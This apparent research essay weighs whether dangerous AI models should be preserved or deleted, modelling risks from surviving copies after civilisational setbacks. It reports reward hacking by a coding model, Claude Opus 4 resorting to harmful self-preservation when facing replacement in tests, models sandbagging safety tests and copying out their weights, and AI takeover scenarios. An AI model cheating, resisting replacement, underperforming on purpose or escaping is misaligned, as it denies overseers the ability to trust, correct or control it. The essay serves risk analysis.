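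Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Reinforcement learning naturally leads to this when the scoring doesn't distinguish real success from fake success. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR found Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated. Kaplan also warns in a post that flawed reward schemes can lead agents to chase scores or develop misaligned behaviour. Anyone who rebuilt a capable model using similar rewards could get one that cheats in a similar way, even without having seen the original.

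The pressure doesn't completely determine the result. Scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

A tendency that training rewards is therefore more likely to reappear in a rebuilt model than one that arose by accident or was added deliberately. Suppose a saboteur had trained the lost model to leak data whenever it saw a certain phrase. Training a new model from scratch on clean data would not teach it to respond to that phrase, but it might well learn to cheat on tests, because training can reward cheating.

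## How the survival of dangerous systems changes long-run risk

A society that lost its AI systems in a catastrophe could probably rebuild them eventually, and would then face the dangers of building them a second time. MacAskill's essay *Rerunning the time of perils* (December 2025) estimates how much this adds to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Extinction is the obvious example. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) cites two more from fellow philosopher Toby Ord: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

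MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that sets civilisation's technology back by at least 100 years. He expects people to recover from one, and puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95% even if only 8 million people survived. But they would then have to develop advanced AI again, and could fail where their predecessors had succeeded. He calls the extra existential risk from such setbacks Sisyphus risk.

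The setbacks he considers come after superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If several rival powers had such systems, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still wreck civilisation. So could a failed AI takeover, in which people defeated the hostile systems but lost their power grids in the process. A failed takeover would be especially dangerous in the long run, because copies of the hostile systems might survive.

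### The arithmetic of a rerun

Let p be the chance that the first run, the passage through the arrival of advanced AI, ends in existential catastrophe. Let q be the chance of a catastrophic setback if it doesn't. For the extra risk to materialise, civilisation has to survive the first run (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail in the second run (p again). With at most one setback, the total is:

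existential risk = p + (1 − p)qp

MacAskill takes p from Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, or 17%, and supposes that q is 10%. The total is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 18.4%. Sisyphus risk accounts for 1.4 percentage points of this.

Civilisation could also suffer one setback after another. Let E be the chance that it eventually fails, however many runs it takes. After each setback it is back where it started, so it faces E again:

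E = p + (1 − p)qE

Rearranging gives:

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The table keeps p at 17% and varies q.

| Chance of a setback after each successful run | Risk with at most one setback | Risk with repeated setbacks | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24% | 29% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 30% | 67% | 4.0 |

Repeated setbacks hardly matter unless q is large, but even a single setback can change priorities. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after the arrival of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that the next run fails, the indirect risk is 0.5%, five times the direct risk.

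One reader who replied to the essay thought 10% was too high for q. AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few of them could hold the expertise of nearly every profession, so a pandemic might not be able to cause a setback once robots could do most physical work.

### Would the next run be just as risky?

Both formulas assume that p and q are the same in every run, but a collapse would change the conditions for the next attempt. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that collapse and recover. Civilisations that recovered no more than 15% after each collapse soon exhausted their reduced resources and went through three cycles in 1,000 years. Other simulated civilisations went through two, with longer periods of growth in between. These results depend on the modellers' chosen settings, but they illustrate how one collapse could make the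 next more likely.

Real survivors might find that their predecessors had already burned the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. This would slow their recovery, giving any leftover AI systems more time to decay.

If the second run carries a different risk, p₂, Sisyphus risk becomes (1 − p)qp₂. MacAskill suspects that p₂ is higher than p because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, and a society that arose after a collapse would probably do worse. If the first run had a 5% risk and the second 20%, a 10% chance of a setback would add 1.9 percentage points to the total risk, nearly two-fifths of the original 5%.

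Another reader gave a good reason to expect the opposite. The problem of making AI safe might simply be solvable or unsolvable with the available methods, even if nobody yet knows which. Repeated attempts would then be like tossing a coin with two identical sides, which lands the same way every time. A civilisation that has solved the problem once would know that it is solvable, and should be able to solve it again.

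The truth could lie between these cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that every attempt fails, and that otherwise each attempt has a 7.8% chance of failing. The risk of the first run is still 17%. But a civilisation that survives it knows the problem is not that hard, so the second run has a risk of only 7.8%, and Sisyphus risk falls from 1.4 points to about 0.65. This assumes that the survivors can still do whatever worked before.

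### Which knowledge would survive?

MacAskill expects the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 90 to 99% of humanity to lose nearly everything people had learned about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Stored files would decay. Very few people work on alignment, and the catastrophe would probably kill most of them and leave the rest busy staying alive. Knowledge of farming would survive much better because so many people have it.

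A reply to the essay argued that the loss of alignment knowledge matters mainly relative to the loss of AI knowledge in general. Forgetting both would be less dangerous than forgetting how to make AI safe while remembering how to make it powerful. This imbalance is plausible given how many people might have each kind of knowledge. If 1,000 people understand alignment well and a million know how to train neural networks, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people at random would leave about one alignment expert and 1,000 people who could train networks.

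One reader thought the most important ideas behind modern AI would fit in a small book, if people were willing to do a lot of tedious work to apply them. That work could be considerable, since AI models failed to match a published training method even when they had the full paper.

The reader who raised the imbalance later reconsidered, reasoning that people who remembered how to build AI could also study how to make it safe, and would have plenty of time if they were still waiting for enough computing power. This hope is reasonable because relearning how to make advanced chips would probably take longer than relearning training methods. It would be much weaker if survivors found a warehouse of working chips.

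Peter Salib also replied, distinguishing between preserving alignment knowledge and rediscovering it. Some current alignment methods, particularly those based on reinforcement learning, are closely related to the methods that make models capable, so people who rediscovered how to build powerful AI might also rediscover much of alignment. How much this would help depends on whether such methods work on superintelligent systems, which is uncertain.

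Putz expects survivors to invest heavily in recovering old knowledge, and says they would know their predecessors had built something like artificial general intelligence. He thinks this would radically change how governments approached AI and could make the second attempt easier. Investors would also know that AI was worth funding, so development might start earlier and move faster. He is unsure whether that would be good or bad.

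MacAskill puts little weight on the idea that survivors would be more careful, because he doesn't think the Spanish flu prepared the world for Covid-19. One reader disagreed, pointing to how quickly scientists developed vaccines. After a failed AI takeover, survivors would at least know which technology to watch.

### Uneven survival

The worst case after a collapse is uneven survival, in which somebody finds a working copy of a dangerous model and a machine to run it on, but no record of what the model did. This is worse than total loss, which would leave the next society no old systems to worry about, or complete survival, which would preserve the warnings along with the systems.

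This could easily happen because people copy some files far more than others. Suppose any one copy of a file has a 1% chance of surviving a collapse in readable form, independently of the rest. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model, at least one copy would almost certainly survive. If its developer had kept three copies of the internal report explaining why the model was dangerous, the chance that any survived would be about 3%. Published safety papers would be much more likely to survive than the report, but they might not mention that model.

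MacAskill's formula can include a surviving system. Let s be the chance that a dangerous system survives a setback in usable form, and r the existential risk that it adds to the next run:

extra risk = (1 − p)qsr

If p is 17%, q is 10%, s is 20% and r is 10 percentage points, the extra risk is about 0.17 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the Sisyphus risk in MacAskill's example. The values of s and r are only illustrative, but the result stays small unless setbacks are likely, because the formula includes only harm that follows a collapse. It leaves out the harm a stored copy can do while civilisation is intact.

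### The risk from a dormant copy

A simple model shows how the danger from a dormant copy depends on how long it lasts. Each year, somebody reactivates it with harmful results with probability h, or it is permanently lost with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens and the same chances apply the following year. If H is the chance that harm comes before loss:

H = h + (1 − h − d)H

which gives:

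H = h / (h + d)

Suppose a surviving copy of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of causing harm each year. If the� chance of losing the copy is 1% a year, the chance that it ever causes harm is about 9%. If the chance of losing it is 0.0001% a year, the chance that it ever causes harm is over 99%. Where there are many copies, what matters is the chance of losing the last one, which can be tiny for a popular model even if individual copies disappear all the time.

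| Yearly chance of permanent loss | Harm within 100 years | Harm within 1,000 years | Harm ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 63% | 99.9% |

Durability makes little difference to the risk in the first century. Cutting the loss rate, d, by a factor of 10,000 raises the risk over that period only from 6% to 10%. The reactivation rate, h, matters far more. Increasing h from 0.1% to 1% while keeping d at 1% would raise the risk from 6% to 43%. For people who care mainly about the next few generations, who can use a dangerous model therefore matters more than whether it will last for millennia.

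### Why the rates would change

The alarming figures in the right-hand column depend on h and d staying constant indefinitely, which is hard to believe.

The loss rate might fall as a copy gets older. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out the consequences of Lindy's law, the observation that things that don't wear out, such as technologies, have longer expected remaining lives the older they get. In the simplest version, expected remaining life equals current age. A copy that had lasted 100 years would then have a 1% chance of lasting to 1,000. Its yearly loss rate would be about 2% at age 100. If the rate stayed at 2% instead of falling, the chance would be only about 1 in 80 million.

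The Conficker worm's decline seems to have slowed once most of the machines still infected were neglected ones, and a file that people keep copying could also disappear more slowly over time. A single memory stick in a drawer wears out, however, so the chance of losing its data should eventually rise.

The danger from reactivation can also grow during storage, as happened with influenza. The H1N1 type of flu disappeared from humans in 1957 and reappeared 20 years later in China and the Soviet Union. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, which indicates that somebody had stored it. The most likely explanations are a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial. It mostly infected people under 20, who had no immunity because they had grown up after H1N1 disappeared. Infections in the young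 were mild, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, so their lack of immunity did not lead to a deadly pandemic.

A similar release nearly happened in 2005. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes how laboratories in 18 countries received test kits that mistakenly contained H2N2, another stored flu virus. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples because nobody born since 1968 had immunity to the virus.

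Defences against an old AI model could lapse too. If a model had been out of use for 50 years, companies might have stopped running the software that detected its attacks. But they could reinstall stored software much faster than a population can regain immunity.

Better defences could also make a durable copy much less dangerous. Suppose h starts at 0.1% a year but falls by 5% each year as people improve their security and lose interest in the model. The chance that the copy ever causes harm is then only about 2%, even if nobody can destroy it. Obsolescence would also lower h, provided that newer systems were better at the harmful task or defenders could use them to prevent the harm.

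Destroying the last copy of a dangerous model reduces risk only until someone trains an equally dangerous one. If a rival could do that within five years, deletion would remove about five years of risk, or 0.5% at the original reactivation rate. The old copy would matter much more after a collapse, because people might be able to run it on simple computers long before they could train anything comparable. Until people had computers again, h would be zero. If they could then run the old copy for 30 years before they could train a comparable model, and h was 0.1%, the chance of harm in that period would be about 3%. If h was 1%, perhaps because many people were looking for powerful old tools, the chance would be about 26%.

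### Lasting threats and lasting effects

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a single action by a system can have lasting consequences even if the system stops operating. A dangerous system can also last for centuries without causing harm, for instance on an encrypted drive in a guarded vault.

An AI system that killed everyone might be the extreme case of a short-lived threat with a permanent effect. The research group AI Impacts argues that such a system would probably not survive either, because it would depend on people to run the power grid and make replacement chips.

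AI Impacts presents this as a reason for a system with long-term goals not to attack before it could support itself. That reason would do little to deter a system that has no long-term goals or overestimates its own abilities.

However, killing everyone might take longer than the system could survive. Researchers from the policy institute RAND argue in Scientific American that an AI would need to run without human support to cause extinction, because it would have to keep acting after society began to collapse. If they are right, a system that lost power in the first few weeks would probably leave survivors, unless it had started a process that continued by itself, such as a pandemic, and that could reach every isolated group of people.

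Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before wiping out humanity, or they would destroy themselves too. By self-sufficient she means able to run, repair and expand everything they depend on, from mines to chip factories, with no people left alive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

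Much of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge and robots. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. He also doubts that humanoid robots will soon be durable enough and cheap enough to repair. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these jobs because automating them would be profitable, and thinks capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. As long as AI systems need people, a collapse of human society would also seriously threaten any AI system running at the time.

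Persistence can still make a catastrophe worse. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the existential risk from a catastrophe by multiplying the chance that it happens by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss. A system that lasts can raise both chances, because it has more opportunities to cause a catastrophe and may still be active while people try to recover.

### Does indestructible code make a risk irreversible?

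It is tempting to conclude that if nobody can eliminate a dangerous system's code, nobody can reverse the risk. The premise is believable for a system that has already spread widely. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop such a system reliably. But for the risk to be irreversible, all of the following would also have to remain true:

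- somebody, or the system itself, can get a surviving copy running;
- the copy can still do serious harm despite the defences of the time;
- people can't contain it before it does that harm;
- people can't change any of these facts at a realistic cost.

Conficker is a counterexample. Nobody has eliminated the worm's code, but defenders largely ended the original threat by cutting most infected machines off from its makers. Those machines remained vulnerable to other attackers.

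The conclusion is more plausible for a widely copied model that can help people make biological weapons, because a user would need to succeed only once. Even then, the risk would be irreversible only if vaccines and other defences against outbreaks stayed ineffective or unaffordable.

Deleting all the code doesn't guarantee that a risk is reversible either. If an AI system helped a group seize permanent power, the group could delete the system and stay in control.

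Claims that a risk is permanent also need more evidence than a long record of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who measures such a failure should report only that recovery hadn't happened by then. If people had spent 20 years trying to remove a model and copies were still circulating, they would have good evidence that deletion was hard. To call the risk irreversible, they would also have to explain why containment and better defences would keep failing.

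## Whether to keep or destroy dangerous models

When a developer retires a model, it can keep the weights or delete them. Stored weights can be stolen, but deleting the last copy is irreversible. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

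### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers need old models to compare with new ones. Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 mostly tried to save itself by ethical means, such as pleading its case, but it turned to harmful ones when it had no other option. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Keeping the weights lets the company bring a model back if it later decides it should.

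Anthropic's promise to store model weights doesn't cover a model that the company trains but neither releases nor uses much, such as one that fails its safety tests. The promise also doesn't guarantee access to the stored weights, and it doesn't mention the inference code and tokenizer that anyone reviving a model would need.

Anthropic has since qualified the promise. Its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, allows for deletion in "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete, and commits Anthropic to looking for a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. As of October 2026, Anthropic had not changed the wording of the original promise. It has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised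 to do the same for other models.

No other leading developer seems to have made a promise comparable to Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that he had seen nothing like it elsewhere. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026), he still considered Anthropic the only leading lab trying to address model welfare. Other companies may well keep their old weights anyway, since storage is cheap.

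### Häggström's objection

In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic has a considerable case for its promise, but thinks the company should not have made it. He imagines somebody discovering, after Anthropic has released a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or another AI system could copy them out.

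Häggström finds this scenario plausible because he has little faith in the tests companies run before release. A capable model could deliberately underperform on them, and people have often found new abilities in models months after release.

He also rejects the idea of keeping weights so that models won't resist being replaced. If a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI system, he argues, it should never have deployed the system. This is a good rule for deciding what to release, but it doesn't help a company that has already released such a model.

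Anthropic already had a rule for part of Häggström's scenario. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for some models. If the company could not secure such a model's weights, even with a temporary measure such as an isolated network, it would delete them, though it expected to do this rarely, if ever. This policy stayed in force until February 2026, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026), so for more than three months the company had promised both to keep all released models and to delete some of them in an emergency.

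The ASL-3 security standard was also not meant to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, by government programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that the models in question would not make such attackers much more dangerous, but the model Häggström imagines would. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger protection against theft for models that could replace scarce weapons experts, but the company does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

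### Locking a model away

One reader replied to Häggström that Anthropic could move a dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, let researchers study it there, and then delete it on a fixed date. Another suggested encrypting the weights, etching them into quartz glass and burying them. Häggström agreed that something like this could make sense in some cases. He wanted the company to weigh the benefits and risks at the time, without an earlier promise distorting the decision.

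Researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they can't learn from logs of past conversations. They can give the model new inputs, search inside it for the cause of its behaviour and check whether a proposed warning system would have caught the problem. A developer might want to destroy a model to hide evidence of its own negligence, which is a reason to let outside investigators examine the model first.

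The deletion date matters because the risk of theft accumulates. If the yearly chance of harm is 0.1%, as in the earlier illustration of a dormant copy, keeping the model for ten years instead of a century cuts the total risk from about 10% to about 1%. Researchers would probably learn most of what they wanted to know in the first few years. Those would also be the riskiest years, because researchers would have to decrypt and run the model to study it.

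Encryption could make the final deletion much more reliable. A developer could store only encrypted copies and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three together could unlock the file. If three institutions destroyed their parts, every encrypted copy would become unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if nobody has an unencrypted copy or can break the encryption, and the developer has to set it up before the weights spread.

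### Would storage benefit the model?

If AI models can be harmed, deleting even a dangerous one might be wrong. Häggström takes this possibility seriously. But *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of digital minds, gives reasons to doubt that storing a model's weights would do the model much good. It compares the weights to a person's DNA. If somebody used your DNA to create happy people after your death, you would not have survived, and their happiness would not make up for your suffering.

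The essay acknowledges an obvious weakness in comparing a model's weights to a person's DNA, which is that weights contain most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA does not contain a person's memories or character. It replies that you would still die even if an exact psychological double of you existed in a distant galaxy.

The answer depends on whether the morally important being is the model as a whole, a copy running on a particular machine or a single conversation. One stored file might preserve the model as a whole but not the other two. The essay reports rough cost estimates from three language models. All three estimates were under $100 a year for storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between a million and a hundred million times as much for keeping all the hardware it ran on.

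The same doubts weaken the safety argument. A promise to store the weights will not reassure a model that doesn't regard storage as survival. *Model weight preservation* also calls Häggström's concern fairly compelling. It suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one, since few people would believe a company that promised to keep even a catastrophically dangerous file.

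Others reject the welfare argument altogether. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly supports archiving weights but can't take seriously the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about its retirement. By contrast, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are less so, perhaps because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Starlight objects to taking models out of service, so archiving their weights would not be enough to resolve the objection.

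For a dangerous model, the welfare argument supports sealed storage more than continued use. It is also a weak reason to accept a serious risk to people, because it is very uncertain whether storage benefits the model at all.

### The comparison with smallpox

Governments have argued for decades about a similar choice, whether to keep or destroy the last samples of the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s, all known stocks were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

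In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus in June 1999, but they postponed the date and have never settled on a new one. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted to destroy the virus because an accident or theft could restart the disease. Supporters of keeping it wanted to develop better vaccines and drugs in case a country had hidden samples or terrorists obtained some. They could later cite the first smallpox drug, which American regulators approved in 2018, as a benefit of keeping the virus.

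Neither side could be sure where all the virus was. In 2014 staff clearing out a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. All known stocks had supposedly been gathered in two places more than 30 years earlier.

Synthetic biology then weakened the claim that destroying the stocks would end the danger. In 2015 a WHO advisory group concluded that nobody could ever completely remove the risk of smallpox returning, because scientists might be able to recreate the virus. Two years later, news emerged that a small Canadian team had built horsepox, a related virus that isn't known to harm people, from manufactured DNA. Both sides could use this. If somebody might recreate smallpox, researchers have more reason to keep working on treatments but less need to keep the original virus, because they could recreate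 it too.

The comparison with AI models holds in several ways. An official stock supports useful research but can leak, an inventory can't rule out forgotten or hidden copies, and destroying the known copies doesn't stop somebody from making a replacement.

But a replacement model would differ from the original. Scientists have published the smallpox genome, which is short enough to print, so the full design would still be in libraries if the vials were destroyed. If a developer deletes a model it never published, the weights are not recorded in any paper.

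Dangerous models are harder to contain than smallpox in some ways and easier in others. A thief can copy weights perfectly in minutes without removing the original, so the owner may not notice, and a running model might help with its own escape. But owners can encrypt weights, which is impossible with a virus. Smallpox also becomes more dangerous as fewer people have immunity, whereas an old model may become less dangerous as defences improve. The WHO inspects the two laboratories that store smallpox, but no international body does the same for dangerous models.

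### What deletion achieves

The benefit of deleting the owner's copy depends on which kind of loss has occurred or might follow.

| Situation | Benefit of deletion | Cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned copies are still running | None, unless it reaches those copies | Defenders lose a reference copy to study |
| Copies survive elsewhere after an incomplete deletion | Thieves have one place fewer to look | Defenders lose a reference copy to study |
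| No other copies exist | Nobody can use the model until someone trains an equivalent | Investigators lose evidence of what went wrong |
| A general collapse follows | Survivors can't run the model before they can train one | Survivors lose a possible source of help |

Deleting a model is least useful when thousands of people have downloaded it, because the owner can't recall their copies. Defenders may want the owner to keep the original, since they could use it to recognise modified versions and test protections against them.

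The case for deleting a dangerous model is strongest when the developer holds every copy and rivals are years from matching it. Retraining costs have been falling quickly, so deletion may only delay the development of an equivalent model by a few years, but that could be long enough to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software. After a collapse, the delay could last decades.

### Deletion by court order

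Regulators already order companies to delete models, but because of how the companies obtained or used data, not because the models are dangerous. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, which it had accused of deceptively harvesting Facebook users' data to target political advertising, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. The FTC has since issued similar orders to a photo app, to Weight Watchers and to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had misidentified customers as criminals.

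Private parties have also started asking for model deletion. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. By the time Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate.

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that these orders can be grossly disproportionate. The FTC's standard wording covers any model that came even partly from unlawful data, so a tiny amount of bad data could force a company to destroy an enormously valuable model. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much each outcome would hurt the people affected, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A court dealing with a dangerous model would probably need to give culpability less weight, because a careful company can also produce one by accident.

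An inspector can check that a company has removed particular files from particular machines and stopped offering the model. The inspector can also search backups, read access logs and question staff under oath. None of this can prove that no other copy exists. Stanford held a copy of Eurisko for decades while Lenat said he had none. More than one company also often has copies of a large model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on platforms they operate, so an order to delete a Claude model might also have to cover those two companies.

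Modified copies are even harder to find, and a rival that trained its own model on the original model's answers may not be a party to the case. Some orders also allow exceptions. The FTC told the camera maker Ring to delete its affected models unless this was "technically infeasible".

Courts can make full deletion more likely by punishing companies that hide copies and protecting employees who report hidden copies. These measures give a company that wants to stay in business a strong reason to comply, but they have little effect on a thief or a foreign government with a copy. Court-ordered deletion can therefore take a model off the market quite reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that no copies remain.

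### Keeping safety knowledge

MacAskill is more worried about what civilisation would lose. He proposes recording the main ideas of alignment research on paper, microfilm or etched metal, which people could read with simple tools, and storing copies in several places. He also raises the possibility of preserving aligned AI systems, though he expects this to be technically tricky.

The written part of an archive would be cheap to produce. Even if each copy of a report independently had only a 1% chance of surviving a collapse, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of 500 copies survived. An archive could therefore make people much less likely to find a dangerous model without a warning, provided the warning named the model and described what it did.

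Some safety knowledge is of little help to anyone trying to build a dangerous system. Examples include accounts of past accidents, lists of dangerous models, descriptions of how models cheated on tests, and the history of attempts to regulate AI. Methods for making models safe are harder to separate from methods for making them capable, as Salib's point about reinforcement learning suggests. A full explanation of how to train a model to follow human instructions would also help someone build a more useful model, and perhaps a more dangerous one.

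Archivists could partly solve this by making some material harder to read. They could print the warnings in ordinary type and store the technical methods on a medium that takes advanced equipment to read, such as Microsoft's glass plates, so that people would get the methods only when they were already close to building AI themselves. The timing would be unreliable, since a society might develop AI and the reading equipment in either order. If AI came first, people could build powerful systems before they knew how to make them safe.

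Preserving an aligned model would be much riskier than preserving a book about alignment. The weights would contain the model's dangerous abilities along with its good behaviour, and whoever found them could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The finders also couldn't easily check for hidden flaws that its makers might have missed. The model could still be valuable, since it could answer questions that a book didn't cover. That would justify the risk only if the model was too weak to do much harm, or if the finders already had models at least as capable.

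A developer that keeps a model could also store a warning with it. Anthropic plans to preserve each retired model's weights along with a report that includes an interview with the model. If such a report is stored only on the company's servers, it won't help someone who finds a stray copy of the weights. Common model formats have room for text in the file's header, so a developer could put a short description of the known dangers there. Anyone could remove the warning, but it would remain in any copy made without altering the file.
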